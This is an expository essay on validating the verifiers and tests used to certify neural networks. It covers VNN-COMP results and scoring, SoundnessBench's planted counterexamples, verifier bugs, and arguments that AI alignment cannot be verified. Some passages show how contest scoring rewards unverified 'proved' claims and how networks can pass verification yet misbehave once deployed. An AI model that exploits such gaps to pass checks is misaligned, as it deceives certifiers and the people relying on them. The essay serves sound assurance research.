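# Validating the proofs and tests used to certify AI systems

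## What it means to validate a way of certifying AI

Certifying an AI system means that someone outside the company that built it takes responsibility for stating that it meets a specified requirement. The evidence can come from proof or testing. For a proof, a program called a verifier tries to show mathematically that the system has some property for every input in a given range. In testing, people run the system on chosen cases and score the outputs. Verifiers have bugs and test suites have gaps, so a pass is only as reliable as the method that produced it. Validating a certification method means finding out how reliable it is.

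*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, describes a neural network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and the network classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. For each image, a verifier named α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to determine whether changing any or all of the colour values by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 could make the network give a wrong answer. The verifier reported that no such change exists for 66.04% of the images, and it ran out of time on 6.58%.

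If a licensing official reads in this output that the classifier is "safe" for a particular photograph, she has to decide whether to trust the verifier that produced the result. She can't check it by trying every change herself. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one or two steps, there are roughly 10^2147 altered images. She can't rely on reputation alone either, because α,β-CROWN won the 2026 contest even though the organisers charged it with one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one. Nor can she look up the ground truth, meaning the right answer known by some route other than the method under test. For these problems it is "generally not known a priori", as Ladner and colleagues put it.

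### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers have used the terms "verification" and "validation" for decades, though not always in the same way. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the agency's framework for independent checks on its software, takes its definitions from a standard called IEEE 1012. Verification means checking whether a product conforms to its requirements, and validation means checking whether it solves the right problem and serves its intended use. The current edition of the standard (IEEE, 2025) makes the same distinction. A classifier can pass verification but fail validation. For example, it may be proven to withstand faint pixel noise when its users need it to work on foggy roads, which the proof doesn't cover.

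ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the common vocabulary of the international standards bodies, draws the distinction differently. Verification confirms that a claim is true, typically a claim about results already obtained, while validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. Both vocabularies tie validation to use, and the same applies when validating a method rather than a product. Toxicologists have long worked this way. Before a regulator accepts a new laboratory test for a poison, independent scientists evaluate whether the test is reliable and whether it is relevant to its purpose. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* sets out principles for this evaluation, written for biology, and suggests that they may apply to other test methods.

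ISO/IEC define testing as determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure. A requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, in general or in detail. A specification is narrower than a requirement. Verification researchers use the word for the exact statement of the property to prove or test, together with the inputs it covers. A declaration is a maker's attestation that its own product conforms. Certification is the same attestation by a third party, the certifier, who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Accreditation is the ISO/IEC term for certifying the certifier's own competence, impartiality and consistency. A certificate does not by itself carry any legal guarantee.

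### The verification problem as a formula

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the problem that a neural network verifier tries to solve as

∀x ∈ C: h(x) > 0, where h(x) = s(f(x)).

This means that h(x) is greater than zero for every x in C, where x is any one input and C is the set of inputs that the claim covers. The network f takes a list of d numbers and returns K numbers. For the classifier above, d is 3,072 (the colour values of one image) and K is 10 (one score per class, with the highest score giving the network's answer). For small changes to a photograph x₀, C contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single number, and ε is the limit on that change, here 2/255 on a scale where full brightness is 1.

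The function s turns the network's scores into one number that is positive exactly when the property holds. If y is the correct class, s subtracts each other class's score from the score for y and keeps the smallest difference. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the scores are 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and less for everything else. Then h is 0.5, the margin by which the network is right. If an altered image in C lowers the cat score to 3.7 and raises the dog score to 3.8, h is −0.1 and the image is a counterexample, meaning an allowed input for which the property fails. A single counterexample makes the whole formula false.

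A verifier is sound if it reports that a formula holds only when no counterexample exists in C. It is complete if it can prove every formula that holds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, gives both definitions and notes that an incomplete verifier answers "don't know" when it fails to prove a true property.

The simplest kind of verifier starts with an interval for each pixel value, from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε, and works out layer by layer what interval each neuron's output must lie in, until it has an interval for h. Each interval contains all the true values but is usually wider than necessary, because the calculation doesn't account for all the neurons depending on the same picture. If the interval for h runs from 0.2 to 0.9, the property is proved. If it runs from −0.3 to 0.9, there may be a counterexample, or the bound may just be loose. A complete verifier then splits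 the problem into smaller cases and computes tighter bounds for each, continuing until it has settled them all. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that this problem is NP-complete for the usual kinds of network. In practice, this means that with every known method the running time can increase enormously as the network grows, which explains the 6.58% of timeouts.

Soundness or completeness alone is of little use, since a program can be sound by always answering "don't know" or complete by always answering "proved". Soundness matters more for certification, because a false proof (a claim that the property holds when it does not) misleads the certifier, while a "don't know" only gives her no new information. Zhou and colleagues stress that a verifier with a rigorous design may still contain errors in its implementation. They got false proofs out of three well-established tools by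 planting hidden counterexamples in small networks.

### The chain from requirement to certifier

The verifier is only one link in what the woman at the licensing office relies on. The whole chain, for her classifier, looks like this:

| Link | In the classifier's case | Error possible at this link |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "Small changes to a picture must not change the answer" | It leaves out a danger that users will meet |
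| Specification | The formula, with chosen photographs and ε = 2/255 | The formula does not express the requirement |
| Model of the system | The file with the network that the verifier reads | The file and the running system behave differently |
| Verifier or test suite | α,β-CROWN, or a set of altered images with a grader that marks the answers | A false proof; test cases that miss the fault; a grader that marks wrong answers right |
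| Result | "66.04% certified" | A reader takes it to mean more than it does |
| Certifier | The person who signs | She lacks the competence, or yields to the maker |

Turning a requirement into a specification is not trivial even for a property that fits on one line, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). In VNN-LIB, the standard language for such specifications, the one-line definition of robustness for a set of small images grows to a couple of thousand lines. VNN-LIB also supported only queries about whether an input with given features exists, so the writer had to negate the property by hand, and a mistake there yields a valid proof of the wrong statement. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing, which should catch malformed specifications but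 won't catch a well-formed one with the wrong ε.

Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish the trained network f from f*, its translation into a standard file format, which is what the verifier examines. Most verifiers also assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas computers round. The difference is usually tiny, but it can do harm. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks built so that the full-precision version passes verification and the deployed version misbehaves, and it identifies no sound verifier that resists this trick. The deployed system also includes a program that crops and rescales the camera image before passing it to f.

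Systems too large to prove anything about are evaluated with test suites instead, which raises the further question of construct validity, or whether a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Position* (2026) argues that regulations in several jurisdictions now presuppose ways of verifying AI that only partly exist, and that the behavioural tests used to fill the gap are informative but "routinely treated as more conclusive than they are". People can make the same mistake with proofs. The figure of 66.04% is the share of photographs in one test set for which the network's answer is correct and stays the same under small changes to the photograph. It does not mean that the classifier has a 66% chance of being safe, and it guarantees nothing about new photographs.

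*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for certification by institutions that have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, but concedes that the industry may capture those institutions. Its remedies include independent oversight of the certifiers and periodic reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent verdicts. Such reviews would expose one lax certifier among strict ones, but would not reveal the problem if all certifiers were lax.

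A strong part of a certification does not make up for a weak one. If the specification for a car leaves out fog, a flawless verifier could prove that the car meets the specification, and the car could still fail in fog.

### Why the false acceptance rate matters

Any of these errors can end in a false acceptance: a pass, from a proof or a test, for a system that lacks the property. How much harm a given rate of false acceptance does depends on how many bad systems come up for certification in the first place, and Bayes' rule gives the connection:

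P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / [P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) + P(pass | safe) × P(safe)]

The bar means "given that". The left side is the chance that a system with a certificate is unsafe, which is what a buyer wants to know. P(pass | unsafe) is the false acceptance rate.

Suppose 10% of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and a certification method passes 90% of the safe systems and 5% of the unsafe ones. It certifies 810 safe systems and 5 unsafe ones, so 0.6% of the certified systems are unsafe. If the method instead passed 50% of the unsafe systems and still 90% of the safe ones, it would certify 810 safe systems and 50 unsafe ones, and 5.8% of the certified systems would be unsafe. Without certification, 10% would be unsafe, so the second method reduces the share of unsafe systems by less than half.

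The two methods look alike from outside, since the good one passes 81.5% of all applicants and the poor one passes 86%. Those pass rates don't show that a certificate from the good method is worth nearly ten times as much as one from the poor method.

Rejecting safe systems by mistake makes a pass less reliable, but by less than certifying unsafe ones does. If the good method passed only half of the safe systems, 5 of 455 certified systems (1.1%) would be unsafe. The makers of the 450 safe systems that failed would have reason to complain, but a buyer could still rely on the certificate. The share of unsafe applicants matters more. If half of them were unsafe, 5.3% of certificates would be wrong even under the method with the 5% false acceptance rate.

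A certifier needs to know the false acceptance rate, and to measure it she needs systems that she already knows to be unsafe. Contest results are a poor substitute. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems in the main track of the 2026 contest with one recorded error, but the denominator for a false acceptance rate is the number of problems where the property fails, not the number solved. When tools disagreed, Ladner and colleagues required the tool that reported a violation to produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof counted as correct if no rival refuted it. A sound verifier has a false acceptance rate of zero with respect to the specification, but the buyer cares about the requirement, and the rate for that depends on the whole chain.

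### Five ways for a check to be independent

Checking a method with itself would settle little, so people ask for an independent check. They can mean any of five things by it.

1. People and money. Whoever does the checking is not under the control of those who built the thing and does not gain from a pass. The Malaysian government's *Definition of IV&V* asks for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adapts this to software that AI agents write and other AI agents check, and replaces the financial part with independence of incentive: the checking agent's objective must not depend on the building agent's success.

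2. Code. The check shares no software with the method it checks: no common library, solver or file reader. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which come from different teams, were not independent in this sense when Zhou and colleagues tested them, because both computed their bounds with the same package.

3. Data. The check uses cases that played no part in building the system or in tuning the method. *Who Verifies the Builder?* would withhold the test material from the builder, who sees only reproducible counterexamples.

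4. Specification. Someone goes back to the requirement and writes a fresh formal statement of it, without copying the first one.

5. Kind of reasoning. The check reaches its verdict by a different sort of argument. Running the network on one altered photograph and looking at the answer is a different sort of argument from computing bounds over all of C.

A check may be independent in some ways but not others. If a consultancy runs the same verifier on the same two files as the developer, only its people and money are independent, so it will reproduce any false proof the developer got. Even two checks that share no people, code or data may err on the same cases.

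## The argument that no verifier can finally be verified

If the licensing official doubts α,β-CROWN, she can check its results with a second program, but she can doubt that program too. This is an infinite regress, because each answer raises the same question again. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2016) used this regress to argue that nobody can fully verify a proof, a piece of software or an AI system. He counts anything that checks a proof step by step as a verifier, including a person.

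1. A proof gives people reason to believe its conclusion only as far as they trust whoever or whatever checked it.
2. Every checker can make mistakes.
3. So the checker needs checking, by another checker that can also make mistakes.
4. The supply of checkers runs out. The last one is typically a single human being, whose brain nobody knows how to verify.
5. No proof therefore comes with a 100% guarantee, and more checking only makes it more probable that the proof is right.

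Much of this is older than his paper. He quotes the mathematician Cristian Calude and colleagues, who wrote that "eventually one runs out of agents who could check the proof". He also quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who asks in *Mechanizing Proof* whether a strict believer in formal proof would also have to formally verify the proving software. MacKenzie compares this to Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards.

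The conclusion follows, but it leaves open how much doubt remains. Suppose that one submitted proof in twenty is wrong, and that a checker passes every correct proof and one wrong proof in a thousand. About one accepted proof in 19,000 is then wrong. If the official thinks there is a 1% chance that the checker is broken and passes everything, the figure becomes about one in 1,700, so her doubt about the checker matters far more than its advertised error rate. If she also thinks there is a 1% chance that her inspection of the checker was worthless, and that the checker is then as likely to be broken as not, the figure becomes about one in 1,200. The chance that an accepted proof is wrong never reaches zero, but each further level of doubt changes it less, as long as each doubt is small.

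### Where the chain might stop

Yampolskiy sorts verifiers partly by who or what does the checking. The traditional verifier is a human mathematician, who is not very reliable. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. The mathematical community is more reliable because its members catch each other's mistakes. A mechanical verifier is a program that checks each step against fixed rules. It can check proofs too long for any person to read, such as a computer-generated proof of 200 terabytes, but it is worse than people at seeing the point of a proof. A hybrid verifier is typically a mathematician working with such a program, and a self-verifier checks its own accuracy. His list also includes an "axiomatically correct" verifier, which people accept without justification, as they do in practice with the last checker in any chain.

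De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, thought the chain of verifiers should stop at the mathematical community. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and others rework and use it. A proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. A third group then obtained a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

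Nobody reads the proofs that verifiers produce, so those proofs can't go through this process. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". He can believe it blindly or not at all. Even if the verdict is right, he doesn't know how the program behaves outside the limits the specification assumes. They also pointed out that requirements are informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other requires a step that no proof covers.

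That last objection still holds, and no improvement in verifiers can remove it. The objection about reading is weaker. In the topologists' story, a community could not find an error it knew existed. If both groups had written out every step, a program could have rejected at least one of the proofs. De Millo and colleagues also wrongly predicted that for real programs the verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED'". The operating system core seL4 has a proof covering all its functions, according to Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Leslie Lamport, who answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later commented that it made excellent observations and drew some wrong conclusions. He thought it compared sensible engineers who ignore verification with only the most naive supporters of verification. The paper's tone still puts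 people off. Lipton (2019), in *a polemical overreach*, recounts that someone wanted it left out of an anthology of classic papers for the fault named in that title.

The philosopher James Fetzer objected on different grounds in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but held that no deduction can guarantee what a program running on a computer will do, because that is a physical process. He too raised the regress, asking "How do we verify the verifiers?", since the value of a proof meant to cover a real machine depends on how reliable the verifying program is.

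Paulson replies that physicists also prove theorems about models and then successfully predict how planets move. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Gerwin Klein, a member of the seL4 team, told him that they still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the speed of the system, and whether the interface is the one people intended. Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer* that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, and the proof takes one line. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible even in theory, though only with a specification that requires nothing. In a later summary of the debate, Fetzer (1990) distinguished an absolute guarantee of performance from relative, inconclusive evidence, and wrote that the matter depends on how confident people need to be, which few verification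 researchers would dispute.

### Why self-verification does not end the regress

A verifier that checks its own code still needs another checker, because a bug could make it pass its own check. For example, a verifier with a bug that makes it report "proved" for every program will also report "proved" for itself. A less obvious bug can have the same effect if it lies in a rule that the verifier's own proof of correctness uses. Since a good verifier and a badly broken one can both pass this test, a pass gives little information. A failure is more useful, because it shows that something needs attention.

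Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 limits even a verifier without bugs. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them, and it is consistent if it never derives a contradiction. Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for whole-number arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

Let T be such a system and C a program that checks proofs written in T. Suppose T could prove that C is fully correct, meaning that every statement whose proof C accepts is true. Then T could prove that if C accepts a proof of 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. T can also prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it could prove that C never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. Since C accepts every valid proof in T, T would have proved that there is no valid proof of 0 = 1 in T. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem T can do only if it is inconsistent.

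*Bootstrapping Compiler Verifiers*, a paper on programs that verify compiled code, encounters this obstacle partway through a construction and avoids it with "relative" verifiers. In general, people can avoid the theorem's limit by proving a weaker claim. T may well be able to prove that C accepts only what follows from T's axioms by T's rules, but the truth of the axioms remains an assumption. A stronger system can prove T consistent, but someone may doubt the stronger system, and the regress starts again inside mathematics.

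The theorem matters less than it seems to, because a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. Mathematicians have also worked with the standard axioms of set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction. If a checker accepts a false proof, a bug in its code is a much more likely cause than an inconsistency in the axioms.

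### From verifiers to AI

Yampolskiy argues that "AI cannot be verified because AI itself can serve as a verifier", and the regress rules out verifying verifiers. By the same reasoning, nobody can verify a pocket calculator, since people use it to check sums. If verifying means reaching 100% certainty, the conclusion is true of everything, not just AI. If it means getting strong evidence, the regress doesn't rule out verifying either AI or the calculator.

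The step also changes the subject, because the regress casts doubt only on an AI system's ability to check proofs. The official wants to know whether a classifier keeps its answer when the colours change slightly, and a network that could never check a proof may still do this.

Yampolskiy makes better points elsewhere in the paper. He suggests that the more capable a system is, the less anyone can predict or control it, and he quotes Klein, who says that nobody can verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected behaviour. Klein's claim is too strong as a general rule. A proof that a sorting program works covers lists that nobody has seen, because it relies on a specification rather than a prediction of the output. For a system that acts in the open world, though, writing the specification may be the hard part. Yampolskiy also quotes Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who doubt that engineers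 can always list which features of the environment a model should include. That difficulty is worse for AI than for calculators, and it is separate from the regress.

He calls his work preliminary and says that probabilistic checking should give people as much assurance as they are willing to spend resources on. He adds that his conclusion also applies to his own argument, which is therefore only probably correct.

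### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved a limit on verification that holds even if no one makes a mistake. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The proof is short. Take the property "replies to every message and never reveals a password", and suppose a program D could always tell which programs have it. Choose any program A and any input w, and write a new program B. When B receives a message, it runs A on w, ignores the result, and then replies "hello". If A finishes, B always replies "hello" and has the property. If A runs for ever, B never replies and lacks it. So D's verdict on B would reveal whether A ever finishes on w. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every A and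 w, so D can't exist. (For a property that a silent program does have, B ends by misbehaving instead.)

The theorem allows a sound verifier that sometimes answers "don't know", as most of those in the first section do. It also applies only to verifiers that must handle every program. The CIFAR-10 classifier always stops after passing its input through a fixed number of layers, and verifying it is possible, though NP-hard. The theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written, such as its length.

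Another way around the problem is proof-carrying code, in which the maker supplies a proof along with the program. The checker only has to work through a finite proof. This method rejects safe programs for which nobody has found a proof, but makers can often write the program with the proof in mind. Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs for individual programs.

### Two impossibility papers from 2026

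Two preprints restate these limits as theorems about AI, and neither names a journal or conference that has accepted it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the regress as a theorem. The theorem concerns a general AI system that rewrites itself by a fixed rule, and whether an algorithm can tell in advance if the next version will keep a safety property. It assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and that the rule's effect depends only on what a program does, along with a technical condition on programs that never answer. Keeping the safety property after the next rewrite is then a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

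Gumbau Mezquita then imagines a second AI supervising the first, a third supervising the second, and so on. According to the argument, a supervisor must be Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, to audit a general AI. The theorem assumes that each supervisor also rewrites itself. The same limit then applies at every level, so any finite chain of supervisors ends with one that is uncertified.

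This proves less than it appears to. The undecidable question is about all programs, but a tower consists of particular programs, and someone may have a proof about each. The paper also argues that supervisors must be Turing-complete but gives no separate reason why they must rewrite themselves, and a proof checker can run unchanged for years. It concedes that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may take impossibly long. It also concedes that the theorem doesn't apply if the rewriting rule allows only changes that preserve safety. An official could keep a system within these exceptions by treating each rewrite as a new product that needs its own certificate before it runs.

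Gabriel Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that Rice's theorem would not apply to AI systems built from programs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite hardware configurations. That is correct, but the official needs a certificate for only one configuration.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verification method can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. For ordinary networks, the argument rests on the NP-hardness of verification and on the standard but unproven assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. For Turing-complete systems, it rests on Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly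 Turing-complete, because their context and numerical precision are limited, so only the NP-hardness argument applies to them.

The other theorem holds that a sound and tractable method must be incomplete, because it can look at only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so someone who tests other inputs can't tell them apart.

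But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system, including the threshold. A program can get the answer by reading 0.04 from the file and comparing it with 0.05, without testing any inputs. The theorem holds for methods that only try inputs and fails for verifiers that analyse the network itself. Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that verifiers only try inputs when claiming that any verifier that finishes must look at a limited sample of behaviour. But interval calculations, such as the one in the first section, cover infinitely many inputs in one pass.

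Agarwal's experiment shows this. Agarwal trained a small two-input network that was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. An interval verifier proved the property on boxes covering up to 49% of that region, each of which contains infinitely many points, but could not prove it on boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal attributes the failure to the verifier's incompleteness. However, the network scored only 95% on a grid of points, so the property may not have held throughout the region, in which case the verifier was correct not to prove it.

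The claim that no method can have all three qualities still holds, because the theorem about sound and complete methods already implies it. It puts the official in the same position verification researchers were already in, with verifiers that are sound but may be slow or answer "don't know".

### Easier checks and lower standards

The regress matters less when each checker is simpler than the thing it checks. This is often possible because checking an answer tends to be easier than finding one. For example, a verifier may need a long search to find a counterexample, but anybody can then check it by running the network once.

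The claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, because the evidence may be enormous. But if a verifier records its reasoning in simple steps, a small program can check even a very long record. The official still faces the regress, because she has to trust the small program, but she has much less to doubt than if she had to trust the verifier itself.

She also doesn't need certainty. De Millo and colleagues observed that engineers who call a bridge reliable never mean that it is perfect. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, argues that work on a proof yields knowledge along the way, as testing does. He objects to a picture he saw at a seminar, in which testers learn gradually while verifiers learn nothing until they learn everything at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, a newsletter essay, contends, without measurements,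 that verifying the key parts of a system can greatly reduce errors even if it never eliminates them.

An official who accepts less than certainty must still ask how much less. Agarwal advises that anyone making a safety claim should state which of the three qualities it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers, and what falls outside it, which is useful advice whatever one thinks of the theorems. The computer scientist Regehr complains on his blog that many verification papers report how fast a tool ran without arguing convincingly that its answer was right. He mentions research that, without a perfect verifier, found errors in SAT and QBF solvers, the programs many verifiers rely on to settle logical formulas.

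## Testing neural network verifiers for false proofs

A typical neural network verifier starts with an attack, a quick search for an altered input that breaks the property. If the attack fails, the verifier moves on to the two stages described earlier: it computes bounds layer by layer and, if they are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Some verifiers split the input, for example by treating the lower and upper halves of one pixel's range separately. Others split on a neuron. The common ReLU neuron passes on its input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so each of the two cases is easier to bound than both together. A bug that miscalculates a bound or drops a case can produce a false proof.

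Easy problems have a known answer. If an attack finds a counterexample, the property is false, and if the property holds by a wide margin, several verifiers will usually prove it. On a hard problem, attacks find nothing and most verifiers run out of time. If a single verifier then reports a proof, it may be better than the others or it may have a bug, and there is no known answer to check it against.

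### How the competition scores a proof

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, has to score tools on hard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules, which the organisers kept in 2026. A tool gets 10 points for a correct result (a proof or a counterexample), loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets 0 if it times out, crashes or answers "unknown". A tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, while a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool supplies one.

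Suppose a verifier has failed to settle a problem, and its authors could make it report a proof regardless. Let p be the chance that the report is wrong and a rival refutes it. The expected score is

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p,

which is positive when p is below 1/16, or 6.25%. Answering "unknown" scores nothing, so below that level a guess pays. And p is itself a product of two chances: that the property fails, and that a rival finds a counterexample if it does. If rivals find one in four of the counterexamples that exist, guessing pays until the chance that the property fails reaches 25%. If rivals never find any, guessing always pays. Teams don't have to bluff for this to matter, because a bug that produces false proofs on hard problems earns the same points.

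The penalty also seems to be weaker than the rules suggest. In 2025 the organisers scored the contest twice, the second time accepting counterexamples that missed breaking the property by up to a millionth. This raised the number of incorrect results from a tool called SobolBox from 55 to 437. The 382 extra errors each turned 10 points into −150, a total loss of about 61,000 points before scaling. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark (a set of related problems) so that the best tool gets 100. Even on a benchmark of 1,080 problems, where a perfect tool earns 10,800 points, this loss would take more than 500 off the scaled total, but SobolBox's total fell by only 64. This is probably because a tool's score on a benchmark can't go below zero, so a tool already at zero there can add false proofs without losing more points.

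In the 2023 contest, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for 100% of the problems in a benchmark of vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate. The team behind α,β-CROWN had contributed the benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample to any problem in it. According to Zhou and colleagues, people later found Marabou's proofs to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver. No one could have detected this from the score alone, because a perfect verifier could have had the same score. The benchmark was still in use in 2025, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because its makers had removed nearly all the problems for which an attack finds a counterexample.

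### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to supply the missing ground truth. They trained networks to fail on inputs they had chosen in advance, and made those inputs hard to find.

1. For each network they drew 20 random inputs, each a list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, and gave each one a random class, 0 or 1. Around each input is a box containing everything that differs from it by at most ε in any number, with ε set to 0.2 or 0.5. They redrew the inputs until no two boxes overlapped.

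2. In ten of the 20 boxes they picked a point near a corner, by moving every number up or down by 98% to 100% of ε. The network was to give the wrong class there. The other ten boxes got no planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume that every proof on the benchmark was false.

3. They trained the network to be wrong at the ten planted points and right everywhere else in the boxes.

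4. They attacked the finished network and threw out every planted counterexample that an attack could find.

The third step is difficult because its two aims conflict. Training a network means adjusting it to make a number called the loss small, and here the loss is the sum of two parts. The first part averages the following over the planted points:

max{0, (score of the right class) − (score of the wrong class) + 0.01}.

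If the right class scores 2.00 and the wrong class 1.90, the capped loss is 0.11, and training raises the wrong class's score relative to the right one's. Once the wrong class leads by 0.01, the loss is zero and training stops increasing the lead. The usual loss for classifiers keeps falling as the lead grows, so training keeps increasing it, which makes the planted counterexample easier for an attack to find. In a comparison over four settings, an average of at most 1.2 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden with the usual loss, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the capped loss.

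The second part of the loss keeps the rest of each box free of errors. In each training round, an attack called projected gradient descent starts from random points in the box and repeatedly steps in the direction that most reduces the network's margin, returning to the edge whenever it leaves the box. Training then corrects the network at the worst point the attack reached. Correcting one point tended to spoil earlier corrections, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the worst points from the last 300 rounds together. When they used only the last one or ten rounds, no planted counterexample stayed hidden in any of the four settings.

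For the final filter, Zhou and colleagues ran the same attack with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, plus AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Of the 260 counterexamples they had planted in 26 networks, 206 remained after this filter. These lie in very small regions. In the two networks where they measured the distance, changing every number in a planted counterexample by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore a correct answer.

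If a verifier reports a proof for one of these 206 boxes, the proof is false.

### False proofs by tool

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with each kind of splitting, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 versions. Their results are percentages for each network, which convert to these counts:

| Verifier | Planted cases it could read | False proofs | Where they occurred |
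|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | Two networks with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | The same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 | The same two |
| Marabou 2023 | 206 | 29 | Two vision transformers and one network with tanh neurons |
| Marabou 2024 | 186 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | |

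All four runs of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have a false-proof rate of 100% on one of the two pooling networks, but only one planted counterexample had survived the filter there, compared with nine on the other. The 2023 version of Marabou did worse, reporting proofs for 19 of the 20 planted cases in vision transformers. It also reported proofs for all 20 ordinary cases in the same networks, none of which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT could prove. Marabou's developers suspect that the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, is at fault, but the exact cause is unknown.

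The other false proofs came from a bug in how auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the bounds, handled average-pooling layers. An average-pooling layer slides a window over a grid of numbers and outputs the average inside the window at each stop. With a window three numbers wide and a step of one, the first two windows on a row cover numbers 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. With a step of three, the second window covers numbers 4 to 6. The library's developers wrote the pooling code assuming that the step always equals the window's width. In these networks the two differed, and the library returned wrong bounds without warning.

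α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used auto_LiRPA. If the licensing official had doubted α,β-CROWN's proofs for the nine planted cases in the second pooling network and had run NeuralSAT as a check, with both verifiers splitting neurons, NeuralSAT would also have produced proofs for all nine. The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers now use the corrected version.

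### What a clean result leaves untested

PyRAT made no false proofs, but it also proved none of the ordinary cases on the pooling networks. A verifier that runs out of time on a planted case passes the test, even though the test may never have reached the part that might be wrong. PyRAT's results on fully connected networks with four hidden layers are better evidence, because there it proved 45% of the ordinary cases and none of the 18 planted ones.

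Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to test whether the benchmark would expose them. One bug made the bounds too narrow by a chosen fraction. Another discarded a chosen fraction of the new cases after every split. On four small networks, the benchmark revealed the first bug only when the fraction reached 26% to 50%, and the second only at 38% to 45%. A verifier could therefore discard a third of the new cases at every split and still pass on these networks, though Zhou and colleagues present the result as a success. Timeouts probably explain this too. Each split turns one case into two, so unless the bug discards nearly half of them, the number of cases keeps growing and the verifier never finishes.

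The networks are also small and artificial. Their largest inputs have 75 numbers, compared with 3,072 for each of the official's photographs. Zhou and colleagues defend this choice by noting that simple made-up inputs often expose bugs in ordinary software, and that many verifiers would just time out on larger networks. They are right about the pooling error, which had nothing to do with size. But their tests would miss a bug that appears only when a large network fills the computer's memory.

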